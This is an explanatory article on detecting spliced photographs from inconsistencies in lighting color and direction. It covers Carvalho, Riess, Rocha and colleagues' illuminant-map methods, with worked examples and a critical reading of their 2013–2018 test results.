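# Detecting Spliced Photographs by the Color of Their Light: The Work of Anderson Rocha and Colleagues

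## Spliced photographs and the lighting clues that expose them

Image splicing, or image composition, combines parts of two or more pictures into one. It is often used to show two people side by side who never stood that way. In 2012, a picture spread on the internet in Brazil that showed former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva next to Rosemary de Noronha, whom the federal police were investigating. The original photograph came out shortly afterwards and exposed the fake. In 2013, a court found the businessman Dimitri de Angelis guilty of deceiving investors with doctored pictures of himself beside Bill Clinton and other influential people. Carvalho, Pedrini and Rocha (2015) recount both cases in *Visual Computing and Machine Learning Techniques for Digital Forensics*, a tutorial on detecting such pictures.

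Anderson Rocha, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in Brazil, worked on this problem with Tiago Carvalho, Christian Riess and others. Their main methods estimate the color of the light on each face in a picture and compare the estimates. The estimates should be similar for two people who stood under the same lamp. If they are far apart, one of the faces may have come from another photograph.

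Detecting splices by their lighting depends on forgers getting the light wrong, and there are decent reasons to expect that they will. A figure cut from another photograph keeps the effects of its original light, such as the shading on one side of the nose, the glint in the eyes, and the orange cast of a lamp. Resizing the figure and blending its edges do not change these effects. In *Exposing Digital Image Forgeries by Illumination Color Classification*, Carvalho, Riess and colleagues (2013) considered the light hard to adjust properly, but they were judging the editing tools of 2013.

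Forgers also have trouble seeing lighting errors. *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) reviews research in which people could pick out the oddly lit object among a few but found the task very hard in a complex scene. The paper also reports a test by Carvalho and colleagues, who collected about 2,000 answers from people looking at 200 pictures. The answers were right 64.7% of the time, but people recognized only 38.3% of the fakes. In their tutorial, Carvalho and colleagues point out that an examiner therefore cannot rely on the naked eye to judge lighting, and that a forger who did so has probably left traces.

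Riess (2017), in *Illumination Analysis in Physics-based Image Forensics*, notes that researchers widely regard clues from the physics of a scene, such as lighting, as less sensitive to compression and downsizing than the statistical traces most detectors use. Carvalho, Riess and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Photograph Manipulation Through Color Constancy Analysis and Feature Engineering*, observe that these clues also apply to analog pictures. However, their usefulness depends on what is in the scene.

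### Direction and color

An examiner can ask where the light came from or what color it was. The direction clue is the older of the two in forensics, and it starts from the fact that a matte surface is brightest where it faces the light:

$$I = R\,(\vec{N} \cdot \vec{L}) + A$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of a point, $R$ the share of light that the surface reflects, $\vec{N}$ the surface's "normal" (an arrow of unit length perpendicular to it), $\vec{L}$ an arrow toward the light, and $A$ the ambient light. If $R$ is the same everywhere, we can set it to 1. That leaves four unknowns, the three components of $\vec{L}$ and the ambient term, so four points that face suitably different ways are enough in principle to find them.

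A flat picture does not show the surface normal $\vec{N}$. The forensics researchers Johnson and Farid avoided this problem by using only the outline of an object. At the outline the surface is just turning out of sight, so its normal lies in the plane of the picture and the examiner can work it out from the shape of the contour. The result is a two-dimensional arrow toward the light for each person, and the examiner compares the arrows. But Riess explains that the contour has to sweep through about 120 degrees on a material of one color, and that the Erlangen group regularly could not find such contours on the two objects they wanted to compare.

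Color is a messier clue, because the color of the light reaches the camera already mixed with the color of the surface. In each of the red, green and blue channels, a pixel records roughly the strength of the light multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. Take a warm lamp with strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 in the three channels, and a gray card that reflects half of everything. The pixel comes out at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Now take a tan card that reflects 50% of the red, 40% of the green and 25% of the blue, and put it under pure white light. The pixel is exactly the same. (The camera's own color correction then shifts the numbers again.)

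Any estimate of the light's color therefore needs an assumption beyond what the pixel records. A gray-world estimate assumes that the colors of a scene average to gray and attributes any remaining tint to the light. A physics-based estimate uses highlights to find the light's color. Many materials reflect some light in the color of the surface and some straight off the top, as a mirror does, in the color of the lamp. Highlights come from this mirror-like reflection.

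### The color clue before 2013

Gholap and Bora (2008), in *Illuminant colour based image forensics*, were the first to use the color of the light to detect forgeries, and they did so using highlights. On a color chart that leaves out brightness, the pixels of a partly shiny object fall along a line, because each is a blend of the object's color and the lamp's. Another object under the same lamp gives a line that starts from a different color but runs toward the same lamp color. In an untouched picture, all the lines should therefore cross at one point. Two lines will nearly always cross somewhere, so the test needs at least three objects.

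It also requires the user to mark the highlights by hand, and every object of interest must have one. Carvalho and colleagues add that the method works poorly when pixels are clipped (too bright for the sensor to record) or when the camera applies white balancing, as ordinary cameras almost always do.

In 2010, Riess and Angelopoulou described a way to estimate the color of the light without relying on pure highlights, in *Scene Illumination as an Indicator of Image Manipulation*. Their software divides the picture into superpixels, small connected regions of nearly uniform color, and divides each superpixel into patches, typically 16 to 32 pixels on a side. Within a patch, the shinier a pixel is, the closer its color is to that of the light, so the software extrapolates this trend to estimate the light's color. It discards patches without a clear trend and takes a vote among the estimates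 from the rest. It then fills each superpixel with its estimated light color to produce an illuminant map, where "illuminant" means the light that falls on a scene.

The user selected the regions whose light was in question and then read the result by eye, with help from a second picture called a "distance map." In this map, one selected region is black, another is white, and the gray of every other superpixel shows how its light compares with those two. In a genuine flash photograph, the people in front came out bluish and the people behind them increasingly red, as expected, since the bluish light of a flash fades with distance. In a spliced picture of three people standing close together, the maps changed sharply between the first two people and the third.

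Reading the maps could take a lot of skill. In another of their fakes, someone had inserted a woman into a scene outside a restaurant, and both maps looked plausible. The geometry of the scene revealed the splice, because the front of her body faced away from the restaurant's lights and the light on it should have been bluer than the estimate. Riess and Angelopoulou examined about 430 presumed originals and 10 forgeries and discussed cases, but they offered no numerical rule for calling a picture fake. They acknowledged that the estimate fails in some conditions, for example in shadow, on metal and on fluorescent clothing, and they advised comparing only identical or very similar materials, such as the faces in a crowd.

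Wu and Fang (2011), by contrast, assumed that surfaces have no shine. Their method covers the picture with overlapping blocks, uses a trained classifier to choose among three statistical estimators of the light, and flags each block whose light differs from that of a reference block by more than a threshold. This gives it a numerical rule, which the earlier methods lacked. But the user has to choose a reference block where the estimate of the light is reliable, and Carvalho and colleagues found that different choices lead to different results.

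Two examples in the same paper show why inspecting an illuminant map by eye is not always enough. The first is a picture of fruit. The map shifts gradually from red to blue across the genuine fruit, but an inserted mandarin orange at the top right has several green spots, so the splice is easy to see. The second is a pair of group portraits, one original and one with a girl inserted at the right edge. The most striking patch in the spliced portrait's map is the hair of a different girl, on the left, where the estimate is a strong but incorrect red. An expert would sensibly ignore the hair and compare the faces, but their colors are inconclusive. It is hard to argue from the maps that the girl on the right was inserted while the boy at the right edge of the original portrait belongs there.

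Even better estimates would leave some difficulties of this kind. A room with a window and an electric lamp has two colors of light, and Riess concedes that a difference in the color of the light on two people in such a room can come from either a splice or the second light.

Riess and Angelopoulou, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany, developed the illuminant map. They then worked with Carvalho, Hélio Pedrini and Rocha at Campinas to classify faces in such maps automatically. A user draws a box around each face, and a trained classifier compares the faces in pairs. The map appeared in a 2010 paper and the classifier in a 2013 paper, according to FAU's project page, *Scene Illumination as an Indicator of Image Manipulation*.

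### Eyes, faces or marked surfaces

Color is only one of the clues the Campinas group offers examiners. Carvalho's doctoral thesis, defended there on 21 March 2014 with Rocha as advisor and Pedrini as co-advisor, contains four methods: one that uses the eyes, two that use the color of light on faces, and one that uses surfaces marked by hand. Carvalho (2015), in *Illumination Inconsistency Sleuthing for Exposing Fauxtography and Uncovering Composition Telltales*, calls them complementary and says there is "no silver bullet". Which method to use depends mostly on what the picture contains.

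If the eyes are large and sharp, the examiner can use the glints in them. The idea comes from Johnson and Farid's *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Specular Highlights on the Eye* (2007), and Saboia, Carvalho and Rocha (2011), in *Eye Specular Highlights Telltales for Digital Forensics*, built on it with source code that its two inventors supplied. The user marks points around the edge of each iris. That edge is really a circle, so the ellipse it forms in the picture reveals how the eye sits relative to the camera. A standard model of the eyeball then gives the normal $\vec{N}$ at the glint, and the law of reflection gives the direction of the light,

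$$\vec{L} = 2(\vec{V} \cdot \vec{N})\vec{N} - \vec{V},$$

where $\vec{V}$ points toward the camera. In a genuine picture, the light directions from all the eyes should converge on one lamp. Johnson and Farid averaged the angles by which they missed and applied a statistical test to the average.

Saboia and colleagues noticed that the eyes in a picture should also all indicate the same camera position. They calculated the average error and the spread of the errors for both the lamp and the camera, and gave these four numbers to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two classes from labeled examples. Because the calculation starts from random values, they ran it five times and trained five classifiers. They got the best results by labeling a picture genuine if at least one of the five classifiers did.

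On 120 pictures, half of them spliced, this method did better than the original, but still not well. *Illumination Inconsistency Sleuthing for Exposing Composition Telltales in Digital Images*, Carvalho, Pedrini and Rocha's summary of the thesis, gives a classification rate of about 70%. The 2011 paper reports an error rate of 37%, compared with 48% for Johnson and Farid's version and 50% for guessing, at the setting where the method wrongly flags originals as often as it misses fakes. At another setting, the method caught 92% of the fakes but passed only 40% of the originals. An examiner could treat such a result as little more than a hint. Even experienced users find the edge of the iris hard to mark when the eyes are small or half covered by their lids.

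The color methods don't need visible eyes, but they need at least two faces, so they can't be used when the suspicious thing is a car or a statue, or a single person beside a building. *Exposing photo manipulation from user-guided 3D lighting analysis* (Carvalho, Farid and Kee, 2015) describes a method for these pictures. The paper is part of the thesis work, but Rocha is not an author. Its method uses the direction of the light, so it again needs the missing surface normals. Normals are easy to find for a sphere. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) shows a concrete garden ball whose normals follow from a circle fitted to its outline. For other shapes, Carvalho, Farid and Kee have a person supply the normals. People are reasonably good at judging which way a surface in a picture faces, and the three researchers found that an analyst needs only minimal training to do it accurately.

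The analyst sets the normals at points on an object, and the software uses them and the brightness of the surface to estimate the position of the light. Because the analyst's normals are never perfect, the software corrects them with a statistical model and repeats the estimate many times, which produces a region of likely light positions for each object. The regions of objects photographed together should overlap, so an object whose region lies elsewhere probably came from another picture. More than 20 people tried the method on synthetic images, and the researchers also applied it to real ones.

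A method that works on any object can still fail on some surfaces. The weaknesses that Riess lists for lighting-direction methods in general are relevant here too. Hair, synthetic sportswear and patterned cloth do not brighten and darken as a plain matte surface does. The normals of a round column all lie in one plane, so its shading does not show whether a lamp is high or low, and the normals of a flat facade all point the same way. In open shade, there may be no main light direction to estimate.

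## Running the 2013 method on a photograph

Suppose a photograph shows five people at a birthday party. Four of them sit at a table under a ceiling lamp, and the fifth stands in a doorway behind them, next to a window. An examiner suspects that someone pasted in one of the four at the table. (The party is imaginary, and so are the numbers in the worked examples below.)

The 2013 method of Carvalho and colleagues first estimates the color of the light across the whole picture, then cuts out the faces the examiner has marked. It summarizes each face as a list of numbers, joins these lists in pairs and classifies each pair.

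### Two maps of the light

The software first divides the picture into superpixels, using an algorithm by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher that groups neighboring pixels of about the same chromaticity. A chromaticity is one channel's share of a pixel's total intensity, so it describes color without brightness. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 80 and 20 has chromaticities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and so does a pixel with half those values. Riess, Eibenberger and Angelopoulou's *Illuminant Estimation by Voting* (2009) lists the chromaticities of a standard tungsten bulb as 0.476, 0.335 and 0.189, and those of standard daylight as 0.333 in every channel.

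The software then estimates the light on every superpixel in two ways and makes an illuminant map from each set of estimates. Carvalho and colleagues used two estimators with different assumptions because any single estimator can fail. The gray-world estimator treats surfaces as perfectly matte, while the inverse-intensity chromaticity (IIC) estimator needs them to be at least slightly shiny.

For the gray-world map, the software uses a formula that van de Weijer, Gevers and Gijsenij proposed in *Edge-Based Color Constancy* (2007):

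$$k\,\mathbf{e}^{n,p,\sigma} = \left( \int \left| \frac{\partial^n \mathbf{f}_\sigma(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}^n} \right|^p d\mathbf{x} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the color of the light, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the color recorded at position $\mathbf{x}$, and $k$ is a scale factor that drops out when we convert the result to chromaticities. The software works through the three channels separately. The formula has three parameters:

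- The derivative order $n$ decides what goes into the average. With $n=0$ it is the pixel values themselves, and with $n=1$ it is the differences between neighboring pixels.
- The Minkowski norm $p$ decides how far large values outweigh small ones. With $p=1$, a difference of 20 counts twice as much as a difference of 10. With $p=2$, it counts four times as much.
- The smoothing width $\sigma$ sets how strongly the software blurs the picture beforehand to reduce noise.

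The 2012 technical report by Carvalho and colleagues gives the settings as $n=1$, $p=1$ and $\sigma=3$. With $n=1$, the assumption is that the differences between neighboring pixels average to gray. Van de Weijer and colleagues call this version "Grey-Edge" to distinguish it from the older gray-world estimate. A large area of a single color, such as a green tablecloth, contains few differences and so has less influence on the result, which is one reason to prefer Grey-Edge.

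This example uses four neighboring pixels in one superpixel and ignores the blur. Their red values are 100, 120, 110 and 130, their green values 80, 92, 86 and 98, and their blue values 50, 58, 54 and 62. The differences between successive red values are 20, 10 and 20, which total 50. The green differences total 30 and the blue ones 20. The estimated light therefore has chromaticities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, not far from those of a tungsten bulb. Averaging the pixels themselves, with $n=0$, would have given 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22.

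On a set of indoor pictures, van de Weijer and colleagues got much better results from higher norms. The median angle between the true and estimated light colors was 7.0 degrees for the plain gray-world estimate and 3.2 degrees with $n=1$, $p=7$ and $\sigma=4$. But they were estimating one light for a whole picture. A superpixel on a cheek contains little except skin, so there is no good reason for its differences to average to gray, and the estimate will keep some of the skin's color. This is tolerable only if the method then compares skin with skin.

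The IIC estimator comes from Tan, Nishino and Ikeuchi, who introduced it in *Illumination Chromaticity Estimation using Inverse-intensity Chromaticity Space* (2003). It is the estimator behind the 2010 maps of Riess and Angelopoulou. It splits the light from a slightly shiny surface into a matte part of intensity $D$ and a mirror-like part of intensity $M$. In channel $c$, let the matte part have chromaticity $\Lambda_c$ and the lamp, and therefore the mirror-like part, chromaticity $\gamma_c$. The pixel's value in that channel is $D\Lambda_c + M\gamma_c$, and its total intensity over the three channels is $S = D + M$. If we replace $M$ with $S - D$ and divide by $S$, the pixel's chromaticity $\chi_c$ comes out as

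$$\chi_c = D(\Lambda_c - \gamma_c)\,\frac{1}{S} + \gamma_c$$

The picture supplies both $\chi_c$ and $S$. If we plot $\chi_c$ against $1/S$, pixels with the same matte part lie on a straight line, which meets the vertical axis at $\gamma_c$, the chromaticity of the lamp. At that point $1/S$ is zero. It corresponds to an infinitely bright pixel, where the shine has completely swamped the color of the surface. (The 2013 paper describes the horizontal axis as the inverse of the summed chromaticities. This must be a slip, since chromaticities always add up to 1. The earlier paper by Riess and Angelopoulou has intensities there.)

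Two pixels on a blue balloon over the table both have a matte part of 200 with a blue share of 0.375, and the lamp's blue share is 0.25. The first pixel has 300 units of shine, so its total intensity is 500, its blue value is 75 + 75 = 150, and its blue chromaticity is 0.30. The second has 50 units of shine, so its total is 250, its blue value is 87.5, and its blue chromaticity is 0.35. The software has only the two points (0.002, 0.30) and (0.004, 0.35). The slope between them is 0.05 / 0.002 = 25, and the intercept is 0.30 − 25 × 0.002 = 0.25, which is the lamp's blue share. The same calculation in red and green completes the estimate.

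Real pixels are far too noisy for two of them to give a reliable estimate, so the software works patch by patch, as in the 2010 method. It plots all the pixels in a patch and uses principal component analysis to find the long axis of the resulting cloud. If the patch passes two filters, the point where this axis meets the vertical axis counts as the patch's vote.

The first filter keeps a patch only if its long axis has an absolute slope greater than 0.003. This removes purely matte patches, whose pixels form a flat line with an intercept that is just the color of the surface. Riess and colleagues acknowledge in their 2009 paper that the filter also removes some good patches. If a shiny surface has the same color as the light, its line is flat too, although its intercept would have been right.

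The second filter requires the cloud to be elongated. It uses the eccentricity

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances along the long and short axes. A round cloud has no meaningful direction, and a patch that straddles two differently colored objects tends to give scattered clusters. The minimum in the 2013 method is 0.2, which is very lenient: a cloud passes if its short axis is less than 96% as long as its long one. In *Illuminant Color Estimation for Real-World Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2011), Riess, Eibenberger and Angelopoulou had required more than 0.94, which means a long axis between eight and nine times the short one. As Riess and Angelopoulou explain, looser limits leave fewer gaps in the map but let in more bad estimates.

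The vote is meant to limit the effect of these bad estimates. If five patches in a superpixel put the lamp's blue share at 0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.41, their average is 0.28, but the most common value is 0.25. Riess and colleagues reason that good estimates gather around the true color while bad ones can fall anywhere, so with enough patches the most common value should be close to the true color. Voting would not help if most of the patches were wrong in the same way, as they might be in deep shadow.

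Both estimators also assume that pixel values are proportional to the strength of the light, which isn't true of ordinary photographs. Riess and Angelopoulou consider this less serious for comparing estimates with one another than for finding the true color of a lamp.

### Choosing the faces

The examiner now draws a box around each face by clicking on two opposite corners, and the software extracts the same boxes from both maps. The remaining steps don't use anything outside the boxes, including the balloon and the tablecloth.

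Like Riess and Angelopoulou, Carvalho and colleagues prefer to compare similar materials, because these produce similar errors that largely cancel out. They limit the comparison to skin. In their tutorial, they explain that skin is relatively homogeneous and that splices very often involve people. Skin does vary with melanin, sun exposure and genetics, but they argue in the 2013 paper that it typically varies less than the other materials in a scene. That is plausible. However, none of the paper's experiments separates pairs of faces by skin tone, so an examiner can't tell from them how much a large difference in skin tone matters.

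Carvalho and colleagues prefer to have a person draw the boxes rather than a face detector, because detectors miss faces and find false ones, and because someone has to judge the lighting of the scene. The woman in the doorway gets daylight from the window, so if the examiner boxed her face, the method could flag an unaltered photograph.

The examiner therefore leaves out the woman in the doorway and boxes the four faces under the lamp. Choosing the faces takes no knowledge of image processing, but the verdict depends on it, because the rest of the method assumes that the chosen faces shared a light source. For the same reason, the method can't help if the woman is the one under suspicion, since no other face in the picture ought to match hers.

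### Turning a face into numbers

In an illuminant map, a face is a patchwork of flat-colored pieces, one for each superpixel. Carvalho and colleagues compare faces by treating each patchwork as a texture, rather than taking the more obvious approach of comparing average colors. They argue that different colors of light interact differently with the surface beneath and so produce different patterns in the map, some of them very fine.

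The method uses two descriptors for the patterns, SASI for texture and HOGedge for edges. According to the 2012 report by Carvalho and colleagues, SASI uses only the brightness channel of the map, and HOGedge finds its edges in the same channel. This is a little surprising in a method based on the color of light, because an orange piece and a blue piece of equal brightness would look the same in that channel. The classifier therefore gets much of its evidence from how the estimates vary across a face, and less from their color.

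SASI stands for Statistical Analysis of Structural Information. It is a general texture descriptor by Carkacioglu and Yarman-Vural, and it measures how well a pattern matches a shifted copy of itself. For a shift $v = (v_x, v_y)$ within a small window, it computes the autocorrelation

$$r(v) = \frac{\sum (x_{i,j} - \bar{x})(x_{i+v_x,\,j+v_y} - \bar{x}_v)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_{i,j} - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (x_{i+v_x,\,j+v_y} - \bar{x}_v)^2}}$$

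where $x_{i,j}$ is the gray value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}_v$ are the mean gray values of the original and shifted pixels. Suppose a long row of pixels alternates between 10 and 50. Shifted by one pixel, every 10 lands on a 50, and the autocorrelation is −1. Shifted by two, the row matches itself exactly and the value is +1. A coarser pattern would need a larger shift to do the same.

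SASI slides its window over the face and repeats the calculation for horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, at several scales and for a small number of shifts. For each combination it keeps the mean and standard deviation of the autocorrelation over the face, which makes 128 numbers per face per map. The software then subtracts the mean of these 128 numbers from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Carvalho and colleagues chose SASI because it picks up small grains and breaks in a texture, and because it had done very well in a comparison of descriptors by other researchers.

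HOGedge is their own invention. Where two neighboring superpixels have different light estimates, the map has an edge. A change in the light can cause one, but so can retouching, noise, or a change of material or shape. A single edge therefore proves nothing, and the descriptor looks at what kinds of edges a face has and how many of each. It works as follows:

1. A standard edge detector, the Canny detector, marks the edge points in the face. Its thresholds are very low (0 and 10), so it also keeps faint edges.
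2. The software thins out the points. It starts from one of them, deletes all the others in a 32-by-32-pixel square around it, moves to the nearest point outside the square and repeats the process.
3. Around each remaining point, it computes a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how much the brightness changes in each direction.
4. It matches each histogram to the most similar entry in a "visual dictionary" and counts how often each entry comes up.

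The method needs a dictionary because a large face may have many more edge points than a small one, while a classifier needs lists of equal length. To build the dictionary, the software collects the histograms from the training pictures, separates those of genuine faces from those of doctored faces, and clusters similar histograms within each group. The center of each cluster becomes a "visual word." The dictionary for the IIC map has 100 words from each group, so each face becomes a list of 200 counts. The one for the gray-world map has 75 from each group, which gives 150 counts.

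The counts do not record where on the face an edge lies. The tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues illustrates the idea with a picture of two people in which the inserted person's face has breaks where the other person's face has none. HOGedge can detect that one face has more breaks of a certain kind, but it can't match them region by region as a human viewer would.

### From pairs of faces to a verdict

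Inconsistency can only appear between faces, so the software joins the descriptors of two faces end to end. Two SASI lists of 128 numbers become one list of 256. It does this for every pair, and $n$ faces give $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The four people at the table, A, B, C and D, give six pairs. If D came from another photograph, three of the six combine D with a genuine face.

The software compares two faces using SVM classifiers trained on pictures that the researchers knew to be genuine or spliced, rather than by subtracting one face's numbers from the other's or measuring a distance between them. The classifiers use a radial basis function kernel, which allows the boundary between the two classes to curve. Because pictures contain different numbers of faces, one class can supply more training pairs than the other. In their 2012 report, Carvalho and colleagues correct for this with weights. If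 there are 300 pairs from genuine pictures and 200 from spliced ones, each pair from a genuine picture gets a weight of 200/500 = 0.4 and each pair from a spliced one gets 300/500 = 0.6, so both classes have a total weight of 120.

Two maps and two descriptors make four combinations, each with its own SVM. Besides classifying a pair, each SVM gives the pair's distance from the boundary, which indicates how clear the case is. The software passes the four distances to a fifth SVM, which makes the final decision. This SVM learns from the training pictures how much to rely on each of the other four. Carvalho and colleagues call this arrangement "SVM-Meta Fusion."

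The version they recommend leaves out one combination, HOGedge on the gray-world map. It was the weakest of the four, and adding it made the fused result slightly worse. Their explanation is that gray-world estimates change more smoothly across a face than IIC estimates do, so the edges in the map are fainter and HOGedge has less to work with. Three distances per pair remain. For the party picture they might look like this, with positive numbers on the inconsistent side of the boundary:

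| Pair | SASI, gray-world map | SASI, IIC map | HOGedge, IIC map | Second SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | consistent |
| A and C | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.2 | consistent |
| A and D | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.1 | inconsistent |
| B and C | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | consistent |
| B and D | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | inconsistent |
| C and D | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | consistent |

The method flags a picture if at least one pair is inconsistent, so it flags this one. It classifies the whole picture and does not identify the inserted person. An examiner would look harder at D, who is in both inconsistent pairs, even though the pair of C and D passed.

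Because one flagged pair is enough to flag the whole photograph, the method can detect a splice even when the classifier misses some of the mixed pairs. The same rule raises the risk of false alarms in large groups. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pairs and its errors were independent, the method would flag about 26% of genuine pictures with four faces and 40% of those with five. The errors are not really independent, since the pairs share faces, but the risk still grows with every face the examiner adds.

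The rule would also miss a forgery if the forger cut all four people out of one photograph and pasted them into a picture of a different room, because every pair would share the same original light.

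## How far to trust the verdict: test results of the 2013, 2016 and 2018 versions

Carvalho and colleagues tested the 2013 method on two sets of pictures they assembled themselves. The larger one, DSO-1, has 200 indoor and outdoor photographs of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels. Half are unadjusted originals, and half are splices the researchers made by adding one or more people to a photograph that already had people in it. Where necessary, they adjusted color and brightness to make the splice more realistic. The smaller set, DSI-1, has 50 pictures of various sizes from the internet. Its 25 originals come from Flickr, and its 25 fakes come from sources such as the image-editing contest site Worth1000 and a Benetton advertising campaign.

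The splices in DSO-1 are hard to spot. The raters described earlier, who recognized only 38.3% of the fakes, were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers looking at this set. Ten of them judged each picture, taking 47 seconds on average. They accepted 90.9% of the originals as genuine, but they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

### What the 86% measures

In the abstract of the 2013 paper, Carvalho and colleagues give "detection rates" of 86% on DSO-1 and 83% on DSI-1. Both numbers are AUCs (86.3% and 82.6% before rounding), as Carvalho and colleagues make clear in their summary of the thesis. The first figure therefore doesn't mean that the method catches 86 of every 100 fakes, though a reader could easily take it that way.

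AUC stands for "area under the curve." A classifier like this one gives each picture a score, and the user flags every picture that scores above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more splices (higher sensitivity) but passes fewer originals (lower specificity). The curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen spliced picture scores higher than a randomly chosen original. Guessing would give 50%.

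The share of pictures that the method classifies correctly is lower, at 79% according to the abstract of Carvalho's thesis. For spliced pictures it is 67%, according to the 2013 paper, so the method misses a third of them.

The DSO-1 results come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers split the pictures into five parts, trained the classifiers on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Most of the performance comes from the SASI texture descriptor, which by itself reached an AUC of 84.0% on the gray-world map and 79.4% on the IIC map. The HOGedge descriptor reached 64.7% on the gray-world map and 69.9% on the IIC map. The complete method is only 2.3 points better than its best single classifier, but most of its advantage is at thresholds that give few false alarms, where an examiner would want it.

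For the test on DSI-1, the researchers used the classifier from the best of the five rounds on DSO-1 without further training. The AUC of 82.6% is encouraging because other people had taken and doctored these pictures. But with only 25 pictures of each kind, chance alone could have moved the AUC by roughly 12 points in either direction.

The researchers also programmed two earlier color methods and ran them on DSO-1. Gholap and Bora's method classified 55.5% of the pictures correctly. Wu and Fang's method got between 53% and 57%, depending on the training pictures and on how the researchers split the data. Carvalho and colleagues had modified Wu and Fang's published method by leaving out the choice of a reference block, because there is no clear rule for making it, and comparing the faces directly. Both methods did only slightly better than guessing. The 2013 method classified 79% correctly,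 more than 20 points higher than either. Its AUC of 86.3% is a different measure and can't be fairly compared with these percentages.

### What a flag is worth

We can estimate the 2013 method's specificity, or its accuracy on original pictures, from these figures. Half of DSO-1 is spliced, so the overall accuracy of 79% should be the average of the accuracy on spliced pictures and the accuracy on originals. With 67% accuracy on spliced pictures, the accuracy on originals should be 91%, if both figures describe the same threshold. The method would then raise false alarms about as often as the human raters did, but catch 67% of the splices, compared with their 38.3%.

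How often a flag is right also depends on how common splices are. Suppose an examiner runs the method on 1,000 pictures, and 5 in every 100 are spliced. It flags 67% of the 50 splices and 9% of the 950 originals, so the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.67 \times 50}{0.67 \times 50 + 0.09 \times 950} = \frac{33.5}{33.5 + 85.5} \approx 28\%$$

Nearly three out of four flags would be false alarms. The method is much more useful when there is already good reason to suspect a picture. If half of the pictures were spliced, about 88% of the flags would be right. A pass would be weaker evidence, because about 27% of the pictures that passed would be splices.

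The 91% is also an average over pictures with different numbers of people, and the risk of a false alarm grows with every face. In the earlier example, the method wrongly flagged 40% of genuine pictures with five faces. If 5 in 100 five-face pictures were spliced, only about 12% of the flagged pictures would be spliced, even if the method caught every splice.

An examiner who already suspects one person can reduce this risk by boxing only that person's face and one or two others. The examiner has to choose the faces before seeing any results, because trying different faces until two disagree would bring back the extra chances of a false alarm.

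### Loose boxes and processed pictures

The boxes around the faces have to be tight. Carvalho and colleagues compared three ways of drawing them: clicking on two corners, clicking on the eyes and letting the software compute the box, and using an automatic face detector. The detector found all the faces in only 65% of the pictures, so they ran the comparison on those. The AUC was 78.0% with corner clicks, 63.5% with eye clicks and 63.0% with the detector.

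The detector's boxes were on average 38.4% larger than the corner-clicked ones, and the boxes from eye clicks were 24.7% larger. Both kinds of box included background, which the method then treated as part of the face. Some of the drop may instead be due to training, since the researchers trained the classifier on corner-clicked boxes in all three cases. Training it on looser boxes might have improved its results on them.

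Even with corner clicks, the AUC was 8 points lower here than in the main test. Carvalho and colleagues don't explain this. It may be due to the smaller training set, which had about 87 pictures instead of 160 because there were fewer pictures overall and a third of them went into each test. If so, more training pictures might improve the method considerably.

Ordinary image processing did a lot of damage too. The researchers altered the DSO-1 pictures in several ways and repeated the test:

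| Change to the pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| JPEG compression, quality 90 | 69% |
| JPEG compression, quality 80 | 64% |
| JPEG compression, quality 70 | 63.5% |
| Random changes to brightness or contrast | 61.5% |
| Random noise of 1 to 5% | 59% |

(The paper calls the JPEG results "detection rates," the term that stands for AUC in its abstract. Here they are probably accuracies, because each one corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 200.)

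Even mild compression, at quality 90, lowered the method's score by 10 points. Carvalho and colleagues had expected the results to get worse. They explain that strong compression leaves block patterns in the picture, which disturb the division into superpixels. They did not tune the method for such cases, and they suggest using separate detectors for compression and for changes in brightness or contrast.

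An examiner should therefore try to get the original file instead of a copy from a website or messaging app. The JPEG results are a little hard to reconcile with the good result on DSI-1, though, because the DSI-1 pictures came from the internet and most had presumably been JPEG-compressed too.

### The 2016 version

The descriptors of the 2013 method use only the brightness of the illuminant map. Carvalho, Faria and colleagues (2016), in *Illuminant-Based Transformed Spaces for Image Forensics*, gave the classifiers more information. Their software converts each map into three color spaces, which are different ways of writing the same colors as numbers. One of them, HSV, separates the hue of a color from its strength and brightness. The software then applies descriptors for color, texture and shape, which gives 54 descriptions of each picture in total.

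The software selects a combination of descriptors, color spaces and classifiers that complement one another. Using all 54 would not necessarily be better, since many contain nearly the same information. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same pictures, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

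The 2016 version can also name the face that is most likely to be false, which the 2013 method leaves to the examiner.

Carvalho and colleagues report an accuracy of 94% on DSO-1, 15 points more than in 2013, and 84% on DSI-1, or 42 correct answers out of 50. The 84% can't be compared with the 2013 method's 82.6%, which was an AUC. The pictures that reach an examiner probably resemble DSI-1 more than DSO-1, which would make 84% the better guide. The researchers also examined a third set, of questioned pictures from the internet, and discussed them case by case.

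### The 2018 version

In *Image Splicing Detection Through Illumination Inconsistencies and Deep Learning* (2018), Pomari, Ruppert, Rocha, Carvalho and colleagues replaced the hand-designed descriptors with a neural network. The software still begins by making an illuminant map. It then feeds the map to ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network with 50 layers, and an SVM classifies the network's output.

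A network of this size normally needs far more than a few hundred training pictures, so the researchers used transfer learning. They started with a network already trained on another task, because its general ability to pick out visual patterns carries over to illuminant maps.

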